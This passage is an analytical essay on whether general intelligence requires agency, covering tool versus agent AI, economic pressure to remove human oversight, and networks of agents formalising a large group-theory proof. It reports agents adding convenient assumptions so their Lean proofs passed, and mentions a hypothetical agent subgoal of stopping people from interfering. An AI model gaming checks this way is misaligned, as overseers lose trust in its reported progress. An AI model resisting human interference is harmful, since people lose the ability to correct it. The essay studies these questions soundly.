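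One use of an object cannot be deduced from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't help anyone deduce that it can open a coconut, because the first use depends on its weight and the second on its hard corners. Kauffman and Roli made the same point more formally in *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021). They add that the uses have no natural order, so no sequence leads from the known uses to the next. They extend this to biology, where a single protein might catalyse a reaction, absorb light or act as a strut inside a cell.

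Roli and colleagues argue that an AI program can't add anything to its world that wasn't at least implicit in the original description. A planning program, for example, starts with descriptions of objects, their properties and the effects of possible actions, and combines these to reach a goal. They compare this to building with Lego. The bricks may combine in practically endless ways, but their shapes are fixed before the building starts. A child with scissors and sticky tape could cut a brick into a new shape and stick it anywhere.

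They apply this to a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it is using as a paperweight. By moving around at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. It might also push the block to the left. But it would have no reason to treat the first discovery as progress and ignore the second. If the solution takes several steps, and none of them brings a measurable improvement until the nut is open, the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer, and success would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

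This is a real difficulty for programs that learn by trial and error. But the robot already has a clear goal, and it lacks an idea of how shells break. A hungry robot would have the same trouble telling a useful bump from a useless one. Better knowledge of materials or a better search method would help. Yet the paper attributes the failure to a lack of wanting, arguing that to have a goal, one must want something, and "one must have needs to want something".

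They also set a standard that a program could hardly meet. They accept that a planner could work out how to open a coconut with an engine block if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But they say that a use already in the program's description of the world doesn't count as a discovery. A person who picks up the engine block relies on much the same general knowledge. None of those three facts is about opening coconuts with engine blocks, so nobody had to list that use in advance, just as nobody has to give a program that adds numbers a list of sums.

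Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that machine learning finds patterns nobody described in advance. They reply that developers still choose the data and the function that measures success, even when that function rewards something as general as coordinated movement. That fairly describes where the goal comes from, but it doesn't rule out the search finding a new use for an object. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, a 2022 review, accepts that people can see what an object is good for without having used it that way, but assumes, contrary to Roli and colleagues, that such insights "must be computable from the structure of such memories", meaning a person's stored facts and skills. The review proposes a robot architecture that could learn to do this from experience, but doesn't demonstrate it.

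Most of the evidence that Roli and colleagues offer from existing systems concerns simulated evolution. In a program called Avida, digital organisms compete, reproduce and sometimes evolve into parasites, but they have only ever exploited things the designers had set up as potential food. Roli and colleagues say that all such simulations get stuck at some level of complexity. That fits their theory, but also the simpler explanation that the simulated worlds contained little to discover.

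They also use mathematics as an example of creativity that no algorithm captures. Andrew Wiles described proving Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling through a series of dark rooms and finding the light switch in each, and they regard each of these insights as non-algorithmic. AI systems have since settled famous open problems in mathematics, though people posed the questions. The systems produced whatever insight those proofs required without having to keep themselves alive.

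The argument's most durable point is that no fixed description of the world will anticipate everything. Roli and colleagues liken this to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They add that mathematicians rarely meet such truths in practice, and that one can always extend a model to include a behaviour it missed, though there will always be more to add. This is a strong objection to a collection of services with a fixed set of skills, but a much weaker one to comprehensive AI services, which add a new service whenever a request exposes a gap. However, someone first has to run into the gap. A person annoyed by a dripping ceiling may see that a cork wrapped in a waxed rag would plug the leak, whereas a collection of services will look for a plug only if somebody mentions the drip or has asked it to watch for leaks.

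### Curiosity without a life to lead

Drexler accepts part of this case. He finds it plausible that general learning ability depends on human-like learning, because human intelligence is the only known example of general intelligence, and it developed through open-ended interaction with the world during evolution, cultural history and individual lives. He also writes that general competence obviously includes human-like knowledge of the world, and that it would be surprising if a system could gain that knowledge without learning as people do.

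By the time he wrote, researchers had begun to build parts of this into machines. Agents rewarded only for reaching a final goal struggle to learn long sequences of actions, which is the coconut robot's problem. One effective remedy was to reward novelty, so that the agent explores actions that might later serve many different goals. Other agents learned a model of their surroundings and used it to test plans in "imagination", which saves a lot of trial and error. According to Drexler, this kind of search can adapt to new situations and find unexpected solutions.

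Such curiosity is a problem for Jaeger's side. Suppose a robot that is rewarded for novelty plays with everything in the room, learns which objects are hard, and later uses the engine block to crack open the coconut. If its curiosity counts as a goal of its own, then an algorithm can have such goals. If it doesn't count, because a developer chose the reward, then the robot found a new use for the engine block without any goal of its own.

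People learn their goals, but Drexler doesn't expect machines that learn like people to acquire human-like goals. He argues that applying curiosity, imagination and imitation to bounded tasks, even an unlimited range of them, doesn't directly produce a life goal. He suspects that people expect it to because they carry over assumptions from biology. Animals evolve under competition, learn from their own experience, and have one continuous body that has to do everything. Machines don't have to work this way, since developers can separate learning from acting.

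Drexler also considers the possibility that he is wrong and open-ended learning can only produce an opaque agent with troublesome goals. Even then, he thinks, developers could use that agent's abilities to build compact systems that keep the general ability to learn but lack the dangerous combination of knowledge and goals. Extracting a skill from a trained system may be easier than learning it afresh. Here he allows that general intelligence might first have to arise in an agent, and claims only that it needn't stay there. He offers no example of anyone separating a general ability to learn from the goals that developed with it, so this part of his case is a conjecture.

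He also does not think this kind of learning is safe. His example is XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people and making conversations last as long as possible. It did this very well. Its developers had set these goals, which were troubling even though the chatbot had none of its own.

### Agentic and agentive systems

A newer version of the view is based on how engineers build AI systems rather than on biology. In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) distinguish "agentic" systems from "agentive" ones. An agentic system's competence lies in an engineered workflow. For example, a coding agent may consist of a language model and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. The scaffold might store the user's request, run the tests, feed the errors back to the model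 and stop after twenty attempts. In an agentive system, the corresponding abilities arise inside the system itself.

Xing and colleagues apply this distinction to goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning, and propose a design for a system that would internalise all five. The system would break large goals into smaller ones, maintain an identity that changes with experience, predict the results of its actions with a separately trained model of the world, and learn to regulate itself. It would also keep learning after release. In a passage that Downes (2026) quotes, the system updates its own parameters from experience in use and also trains on events it has only simulated.

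Unlike Jaeger, they think that engineers can build such a system and that it needs no metabolism. But they also think generality depends on the distinction between agentic and agentive systems. In their view, agentic systems perform prescribed tasks, while only agentive systems can operate with true autonomy in the open world. By this standard, a collection of services that a coordinator directs by fixed rules would not be agentive, whatever it could do.

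The distinction concerns where a goal is kept, which is separate from where it came from. If a company trained a permanent aim into a model's parameters, the aim would be internal to the system but still the company's. Conversely, a woman who writes her plans in a notebook and forgets them until she looks is keeping some of her goals outside her head, but the plans are still hers. So an agentive system could run entirely on goals that others gave it, and moving a structure from the scaffold into the model doesn't by itself give the system a goal of its own.

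It is also unclear whether generality requires internal structures. *Position: Agentic AI Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, a 2026 conference paper, uses theoretical derivations to argue that networks of agents generalise better and more efficiently than a single large model, and predicts that AGI will come from such networks. Animals also divide the work. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that neurons in the spinal cord can control muscles without helping to determine where the animal is going or why. Jaeger and Xing would answer that an animal's layers grew together, unlike those of an AI workflow. That difference in origin is real, but it would matter to general intelligence only if systems with external parts kept failing at tasks that integrated systems could do.

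### Whose intelligence does a tool have?

Bruiger's objection would apply even to a tool that succeeded at every task. He argues that a tool has only "derived intelligence", which belongs to whoever designs or uses it. He says the goals programmed into a machine are still the programmer's, and so is the intelligence. In his view, only an artificial organism, with its own stake in the outcome, would have intelligence of its own. A collection of services would then have no intelligence of its own, just as a large library can contain more than any reader knows without knowing anything.

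This argument is more convincing about goals than about intelligence. The programmers of a strong chess program usually can't find its moves themselves and can't always explain them afterwards. If the intelligence in those moves belonged to the programmers, they should be able to play that well without the program. They did create it, but teachers also help create their pupils' abilities, and nobody concludes that a pupil's answers show only the teacher's intelligence. Bruiger would say that the pupil cares about the answers and the program doesn't. That may be so, but that is a difference in whose purposes the ability serves, and the ability is still in the program.

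He argues against this separation by drawing a comparison with flight. He says birds and aeroplanes share more than aerodynamics, because both involve an intention to get from one place to another. But an aeroplane's passengers and crew supply that intention, so the aeroplane can fly without having one of its own.

Bruiger is less certain than his talk of derived intelligence suggests. He asks whether general intelligence is a skill that people can automate and use as a tool, or one that only agents can have. He doesn't settle the question, saying only that a machine able to carry out any goal while having none of its own "may prove to be a contradiction in terms". If it were a contradiction, we should be able to name a task that such a machine couldn't do, but Bruiger doesn't name one.

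He is firmer in advising AI developers to make powerful tools that stay under human control, because an agent with its own interests would serve those interests. He also fears that pursuing total automation leads towards machines with a will of their own. Roli and colleagues remark that an AGI able to choose its own goals might be beyond human control, which they think defeats the purpose of building one. Jaeger wants people to treat algorithms as tools. Xing and colleagues do want to build agentive systems, but say these would remain under human oversight.

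## The case that useful AI will be made into agents, whatever the definition

Some people who would accept a collection of services as generally intelligent still expect agents to replace it. In their view, AI earns more and learns faster when it doesn't have to wait for people, so developers will turn their tools into agents or lose to rivals who do. Their prediction covers agents in the broad sense, regardless of who set the goal.

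### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

The dispute began in 2012, when Karnofsky reviewed the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on making superhuman AI safe. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking him about the institute. The institute expected an AGI to try to maximise the expected value of a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, and it wanted to find one that suited humanity. Karnofsky objected that the institute simply assumed an AGI would be an agent.

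Karnofsky's alternative was tool AI, which leaves the acting to its user. In most software, working out an action and executing it are separate steps, so programmers can leave out the second. IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have displayed its top answers and their scores. Karnofsky suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence has the same structure, because a planner has to consider and score its options before executing any of them. He therefore thought a tool should be the default picture of AGI.

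Karnofsky had heard that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this would produce an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others had told him that collecting data is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool could work with the data it has and explain what other data would be useful, and that people could drop their reviews one at a time as the system proved reliable. He had also heard that developers would choose agents to gain power quickly. He didn't deny this, but said it called for security measures against reckless developers and had little to do with designing better utility functions.

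Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year. He was mainly concerned with safety, and argued that a planning tool would be nearly as hard to get right as an agent. It would have to understand what its user wanted, predict the consequences of each plan, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain its choice. The explanation might be useless to the user. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move would be a search through billions of move sequences. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, doctors couldn't tell by looking at the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted.

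Yudkowsky also disputed that software leaves decisions to people by default. Computers reallocate memory without human approval, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders faster than a person can read them. People overlook this software because they mostly notice the programs they interact with directly. Yudkowsky thought that asking a human is usually too burdensome or not helpful enough, though he accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design for advanced AI.

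These examples only partly weaken Karnofsky's claim about the default. A program that adjusts a fuel mixture acts without approval, but it does one narrow job. It shows that developers remove people from a process when human approval isn't worth the delay, but not whether developers would do the same with broad decisions.

### People as the slow step

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* turns the cost of asking into a general argument. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the original time, and the machine's part becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

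$$S=\frac{1}{h+\frac{1-h}{k}}.$$

$S$ can't exceed $1/h$, however large $k$ becomes. Suppose software takes nine hours to prepare a contract and a lawyer takes one hour to check it. If the software becomes a hundred times faster, the job shrinks from ten hours to about 65 minutes, 60 of which are the lawyer's check. Further improvements to the software can then save at most about five minutes, while removing the lawyer would save an hour. As the software gets faster, the check takes up a larger share of the total time, so the client has a stronger incentive to drop it.

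Branwen's example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision, the firm cannot trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good its algorithm becomes.

Human involvement can also make results worse. According to Branwen, grandmasters in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now mostly prepare openings for their programs. People who oversee AI may also lose the skill they need to do it. Branwen compares them to drivers who follow satellite navigation, and sees signs that operational pressure is leading the people who supervise American military drones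 to approve decisions without scrutiny.

Customers also want AI that does the task for them, just as a traveller would rather be driven than given excellent directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

Branwen questions whether even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, is a tool. Google earns money from its users' traffic and constantly tests variations on them. Drivers follow the directions, which changes the road traffic, and the changed traffic becomes new data. Branwen suggests that the whole arrangement is a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. Whether it is depends on what one counts as part of the system. The software that displays a route is still a tool, and the larger system that pursues revenue includes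 Google's managers, who chose that aim.

Branwen acknowledges that regulation, the fear of rare disasters and the possibility of someone hacking a whole fleet at once may slow the spread of agents. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, a post on LessWrong, also finds it likely that economic pressure will make advanced AI goal-directed by default, but calls this "not set in stone". A commenter on the post adds that a chance of catastrophe is itself an economic cost. If goal-directed agents carry such a risk and buyers know it, the alternatives don't have to match them on speed. But buyers might underestimate the risk, or take it because they are in a race, and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who had no part in the purchase.

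### Tactics and strategy

Drexler accepts the economic argument for fast decisions. People are too slow to steer a defensive missile or compete with a trading algorithm, so he expects AI to take direct control of such tactical choices. He doesn't think the argument extends to strategy, where the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people may disagree about what counts as success. A plan made slowly can still be carried out quickly. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike.

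Drexler also argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead. A leader with no time could glance down the list and pick one by instinct. Events that demand a completely new strategy within seconds should be rare, and a strategy approved in advance can allow for flexibility in an emergency. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out, since handing it over would bring them growing risks and shrinking benefits.

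Amdahl's law supports Drexler here. If a company's board takes a week to choose a strategy that lasts a year, deliberation takes up about 2 per cent of the time, and eliminating it would gain the company almost nothing. But if competitors began to change their strategies every fortnight and the company had to keep up, the same week would take up half the time. Drexler's argument is therefore safest where the pace of events doesn't depend on how many rivals have handed their decisions to AI.

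The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler over several months and published his objections as *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another carries it out. In his view, the company will merge its narrow systems into one that decides and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it a more relevant threat than the others.

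A company might keep its human executive anyway, because courts and shareholders want a person who can answer for its decisions. That would fulfil Drexler's forecast about authority but give her little control. She could choose among three merger plans without being able to tell which was best, and the AI would then run the company until their next meeting a month later. Drexler's remedy is to have independent systems criticise one another's proposals, which helps if she can follow the criticism. Even if she signs the plan, the AI is an agent in the broad sense during the month between meetings.

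### Learning by choosing

Branwen argues that tools will be less intelligent than agents, because a system learns more when it can choose what to learn from. If agents were only faster and cheaper, a society willing to wait longer and pay more could decide to use tools instead.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest temperature at which a glue fails. Its oven has 1,000 settings, and the glue holds below some threshold setting and fails at or above it. A program that chooses its own tests starts at 500. If the glue holds, the threshold must be higher, so the program tries 750. If the glue fails there, it tries 625. Each test halves the remaining possibilities, so ten tests are enough, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

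A program that receives results from randomly chosen settings does far worse. After ten tests, it still has about 170 possibilities left on average. To be certain, it needs results from both the lowest setting that fails and the one just below it, which takes about 670 tests on average even if no setting comes up twice. More generally, the number of tests needed to reduce the error to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the range grows like $1/\varepsilon$ when they are random, but only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the program chooses them. Branwen takes these rates from a 2010 review by Settles and calls this a toy problem. Real tests give noisy answers, and most problems don't divide so neatly in half.

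Branwen finds the same advantage at every level of a system. A network can choose which part of a blurred photograph to examine closely and how long to compute before it answers. During training, it can pick the examples that are hardest for it. Other programs can choose the network's design, and a robot can choose what to try next. A collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a program that only studied the collection could never learn to pick up a cup. A robot that tries its best guess, sees how it fails and adjusts can learn to do it.

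His best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in a database of human games, reaching professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that never occurred in the human games. Programs trained only on human games can also play poorly against strategies so bad that no person would try them.

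Branwen adds a short proof that the best possible agent is at least as capable as the best possible tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, as a tool does, so it matches the tool where acting doesn't help and can beat it where acting does. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time for exploration to be worthwhile. The proof also leaves out the cost of training and the damage an agent does while it is still learning. Because it compares only the best possible systems, it gives a hospital very little help in choosing between two products.

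A larger difficulty is that the word "agent" can apply to any program that chooses actions, even one with no lasting goals. The program that tests the glue chooses each action based on the result of the last. But it only needs to remember the highest setting at which the glue held and the lowest at which it failed, and it finishes after ten tests. It has no goals for the laboratory, and none that remain once the question is answered. A network that selects the corner of a photograph for further processing is an agent in an even weaker sense, since its choice affects only its own calculation. Branwen is right that it is "actions all the way down" in this sense, but a system can choose which computation to run without having goals about the world.

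So the argument succeeds against a very strict kind of tool, one that receives a fixed set of data and may never request more. Karnofsky's tool can request more, and a person could approve the ten tests one by one, or approve the halving rule once and let the program run. Drexler's position is even easier to defend, because a comprehensive collection of services would include one that designs experiments.

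The argument is stronger when the experiments are expensive, physical and ongoing. A system that looks for better batteries might choose thousands of tests over several years, and having a person approve each one would slow it down badly. Such a system does pursue an outcome in the world, but it may act as an agent only while it is learning, and not as a finished product. AlphaGo, for example, learned by playing millions of moves, but a teacher could use the finished program just to suggest a move.

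Language models are a further complication because they acquired much of their ability by predicting fixed collections of text that they did not choose. Branwen himself calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but recommends it for controlling complex things, including AI systems. He also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents surprisingly well, since it had learned from text written by people with goals. That is a good reason not to assume that training on fixed data produces a harmless tool. However, imitating a planner for a page of text is different from pursuing a plan for a month, which requires some way to continue the plan after the page ends.

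### One system or many modules

Ngo agrees with Drexler that AI services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that surpasses humans at nearly everything. But he expects the first strongly superhuman AGI to be an agent with open-ended goals. He argues that it is hard to make powerful services safe one by one, and hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

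Combining AI services is hard because many tasks don't divide cleanly into parts. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of them, which drew on conversations, essays and much else he knew, and which kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing.

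Dividing a task between modules can lose information. Suppose a hospital's interpreting system uses one module to turn speech into text and another to translate the text. A patient says "wonderful" in a bitter voice when she hears the date of her operation. The first module passes on the word without the tone, so the translation gives the surgeon the impression that she is pleased. Engineers could add a label for tone, but they would also need labels for hesitation, emphasis and other cues they hadn't thought of. A single system trained to translate directly from recorded speech can learn which cues to keep.

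Ngo points out that such end-to-end training was already beating hand-designed modules on fairly simple tasks. He thinks people don't understand the best ways to organise thought well enough to specify them. His argument allows for AGI with parts, but he argues that it will be uncompetitive if people have to define what each part does. He adds that if a "service" need not perform a task anyone can name, each lobe of the human brain would count as one.

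This is a strong argument for training systems as wholes, and the success of broad language models has confirmed much of it. Ngo also argues that people use the same faculties for most tasks and learn new tasks quickly, so it would be efficient to merge many services into one system that works the same way. Neither argument implies that the system must be an agent, because a broad system can still answer a request and stop.

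Agency comes in with the part that directs the other services, which Ngo calls the overseer and which corresponds to the coordinator in a service collection. To handle arbitrary new projects, it would need to understand the world broadly and plan very well. Its training would probably have to reward results over very long periods, because it must start and supervise complex plans, whereas a translation service only has to handle the current sentence. If the overseer came to have goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services, in which case the two disagree about how well such an overseer would compete.

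### What an agent would add

Drexler answers the wider argument in a section of his report titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He writes that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. He argues that nobody has to put every ability into one system, since development services can supply whatever customers lack. He also says that military and economic competition do not in themselves require self-directed, human-like agents.

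In his view, a unified agent would need the same functions and would only make them harder to see. When the parts are separate, engineers can test each one, reuse those that work, and have rival systems criticize a proposal before anyone acts on it. He also expects end-to-end training to produce strong components for particular tasks.

Separate testing is an advantage, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. But even if services could do everything an agent does, agents could still have compelling value. Drexler himself says that what matters is the quality and reliability of a service and how much time, money and human effort it takes to obtain. If a single agent could organise a company's move to a new office more cheaply than twenty services and a project manager, the company would have a reason to choose the agent.

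Drexler and Branwen are also often arguing about different things. Drexler argues against the need for a general agent that modifies itself and pursues its goals across the whole world. Branwen calls a program an agent when it picks its own training examples. Developers could make nearly all useful AI into agents of Branwen's kind without building any of the kind Drexler describes.

Some arguments try to show how a tool could become an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best plan within a given budget. The most effective resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. This works only if the tool is allowed to consider plans that include itself and the user agrees, though a user who has been getting excellent advice might well agree.

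*AGI isn't just a technology* accepts Branwen's case and adds that setting subgoals is too useful for developers to leave out, because it lets a system work backwards from its goal and break a hard problem into easier ones. The post describes full agency as pursuing goals and choosing one's own subgoals, which might include stopping people from interfering. That subgoal would be alarming, but it would still serve a goal that someone else may have set.

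The economic pressure comes from customers, who pay for agents that serve their purposes. Passengers would not pay extra for a taxi that chose its own destination. But customers may want agents to pursue goals that last a long time and have no natural limit. A fund manager, for example, could tell an agent to keep making money indefinitely, and the agent would still be serving the manager's goal. Drexler considers it possible, or even likely, that people will build adaptive agents to do things like maximise money, and says that these present particularly difficult problems.

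### What the forecast implies for the definition

Even if the forecast is right and every highly capable AI system on sale in some future year is an agent, agency would still not be part of what "general intelligence" means. Similarly, nearly every new car has a radio because buyers want one, but a radio is not part of the definition of a car.

Branwen's argument depends on treating intelligence and agency as separate. He compares tools and agents on a single scale of intelligence and concludes that tools will rank lower. That comparison makes sense only if a tool can have some intelligence, which someone who thinks intelligence requires goals would deny.

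The learning argument could still affect whether a particular collection of services qualifies. If general intelligence means matching people at nearly every cognitive task, and a system can learn some of those tasks only by acting, then a collection that never acts will fall short because it can't do those tasks. Adding a service that runs experiments might fix this. Drexler's collection already includes agents, so the argument is a much bigger problem for a collection of tools only than for his.

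The forecast also doesn't help those who say a general intelligence must have goals of its own. The agents that Branwen and Ngo expect companies to build would serve other people's goals, such as making money, winning wars and booking holidays. By Jaeger's standard, an economy could run entirely on such agents and contain no artificial general intelligence.

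## The case that general intelligence can belong to a network of models, tools and people

Such an economy might itself be the general intelligence. Some researchers at Google think that general ability may first appear in a network of AI agents, tools and people, even if every AI in the network falls well short of it.

Firms already have abilities that no single employee has. An aircraft manufacturer designs wings, flies test flights, runs an assembly line and negotiates with airlines, and no one employee could do all four. Drexler makes the same point about firms and laboratories.

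### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "patchwork AGI hypothesis" for the idea that general intelligence could belong to a group of agents. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. In late 2025 they judged that no individual model came close, because a model that reasoned at PhD level on a hard problem could still make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. But agents differ in what they can do because developers give them different tools and scaffolds, so a group might cover tasks that no member can do alone.

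One example is producing a financial report. A coordinating agent has one agent search for market news and company filings, another extract figures such as revenue from the filings, and a third write code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a summary. If each agent lacks the others' skills, only the group can produce the report.

This shows how skills can add up within one task, but a general intelligence has to do this across nearly all tasks. Tomašev and colleagues accept this, and would look for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, in enough different areas to pass a threshold for general intelligence.

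Proponents expect networks to form because the strongest models cost too much for most jobs. A company that needs invoices sorted will buy a cheap model that does it well enough, so developers will supply many specialized models, along with software that sends each job to the right one. Shared communication standards already help agents find and use one another's skills. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later, if at all.

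The change could also be sudden, because a better coordinator might get far more out of the same agents, just as a new editor can improve a newspaper without hiring anyone. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could even emerge without a central coordinator, if agents buy skills from one another. They worry that people might not notice, since there is no obvious point at which a network is finished and ready to test.

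They cite comprehensive AI services as a precedent, but their networks consist of agents, whereas in Drexler's model agents are only one class of product. A patchwork AGI would therefore show that a collection can have general intelligence, but not that it can do so without agents. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires agents could accept the whole hypothesis. It challenges only the view that general intelligence requires a single agent, and even someone who holds that view could reply that the network had become a single agent, as some philosophers say companies do.

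### Rules and roles

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) also think AGI may arrive through societies of agents. They compare this to earlier transitions in the history of life, such as the one from single-celled to multicellular organisms.

*Agent networks* (Neely, 2026) quotes a passage that places much of a network's ability outside its members. The passage locates collective intelligence in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold". According to Neely, the quoted writers also hold that performance doesn't depend directly on whether a person, an AI or a group fills a given role.

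Hospitals are a good example of how an ability can belong to a group rather than to any one member. A surgical team counts its swabs before closing a wound, and the count prevents mistakes that even excellent surgeons make. If every nurse and surgeon left over ten years, the hospital would still be good at not leaving swabs inside patients, because new staff follow the same procedure.

However, procedures work partly because the people who follow them know when to depart from them. In a "work-to-rule" protest, employees do exactly what the rules require and no more, and the work slows down badly. Similarly, if a typing error puts the wrong ward on a form, a porter who only follows the procedure will take the patient to the wrong ward.

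The comparison with firms is limited because every employee is already generally intelligent. A firm shows that a network can exceed its members, but not that members without general intelligence can form a generally intelligent whole. The brain is better evidence for that, since it can use language although none of its cells can. But brain cells evolved and grew together, which leaves open whether engineers can get the same result by connecting separately built agents.

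AI agents have some advantages over employees. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinator could deal with every agent directly, without layers of managers. Many agents may also be copies of the same model, which makes conflicting aims less likely. But copies tend to have the same blind spots, so a network of them would lose some of the variety that the patchwork idea depends on.

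### The enormous theorem

One large project from October 2026 shows how people and agents divide such work. It concerned a theorem about groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite groups break down into "simple" groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is the complete list of these simple groups, with several infinite families and 26 exceptions.

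The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat it as a collaboration across countries and generations, and consider the role of trust and consensus in such work. So a network of people had established the theorem long before any AI was involved, although hardly anyone could have checked the whole proof.

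*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The agents rewrote the theorem's proof in about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), lists 31 contributors. It credits eight for mathematics and 26 for engineering, including four for both. The team gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof. *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a day-by-day account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes who did what after that.

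The blueprint had 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which the agents claimed from a shared list. Some agents split theorems into smaller statements. Others searched for existing results, wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged code. An agent that needed an unproved theorem could pass it to another agent. The mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles, and the engineers coordinated the system and sped up Lean's checking when it became too slow.

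Early on, the agents often added a convenient assumption to a statement and proved the easier version instead. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid if the assumption was true. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions.

On 13 October the agents wrote code all day but completed only one milestone task. The remaining problems contained many smaller ones, and the agents couldn't tell how close they were to a solution. Axiom split the problems into smaller pieces and required the agents to explain how the pieces would fit together. The project finished within two weeks.

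This episode supports Bratton and colleagues, because changing the procedure seems to have made a large difference. But Axiom also kept adjusting its mix of models, so the new procedure may not explain all of that difference. People also noticed that the old procedure was failing and wrote the new one.

The hardest obstacle was an error in the published proof. In 1986 John Walter had assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups always leads back to the same family, but an agent found a counterexample. Walter's theorem was still true, but the project needed another way to prove it. Axiom consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the key idea came from a theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976. The agents then developed and proved a new result that completed the argument. Afterwards, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter argument that didn't need the new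 result.

The agents contributed some of the ideas, since they found the error and proved a new theorem. The people also did more than name the goal and wait.

### Taking the people away

One way to decide whose intelligence this was is to imagine the project without the people, then without the machines, and see what fails in each case.

| Take away | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Whoever chose the theorem | The agents have nothing to prove |
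| The staff who dealt with the added assumptions | The agents keep building on unproved statements |
| The staff who divided the problems again | Progress stays slow, perhaps for good |
| Lyons and Solomon | A way around Walter's error comes later, or never |
| The agents | People need thousands of working years |
| Lean | Nobody can be sure that the whole proof is right |

The estimate for the agents is very rough. Fifteen people took six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, an early part of the classification (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). That is 90 person-years for a proof that originally filled 255 pages. At the same rate, 15,000 pages would take about 5,300 person-years, though later parts could reuse some of the earlier work.

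The table also shows what is wrong with the test. Every row ends badly, because removing any essential part makes the whole fail. Let $v$ be the share of the job that a group can complete, $P$ the people and $M$ the machines. The test gives them credit as follows:

$$\text{people}=v(P,M)-v(M),\qquad \text{machines}=v(P,M)-v(P).$$

If the people and the machines can achieve nothing alone but complete the job together, $v(P)$ and $v(M)$ are both 0 and $v(P,M)$ is 1. Each then gets credit for the whole job. If each could have done the job alone, neither gets any credit, even though the job is complete.

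Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes judging research papers by something close to the people's half of this calculation. He would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credit people with the rest, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. Though this may be a sensible way to reward mathematicians, it would be an odd measure of intelligence, because a proof that took great ingenuity last year would count for nothing once a new model could reproduce it.

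The removal test is more informative if we look at which tasks fail. Every task fails without electricity, but that doesn't show that the power station is intelligent. If we remove Lyons and Solomon, the project gets stuck at a step that needed an idea, which suggests that they contributed one. This doesn't show that the rest of the network lacked intelligence. Similarly, a stroke that destroys a small part of the brain can leave someone unable to speak, even though the undamaged parts had also contributed much to her speech.

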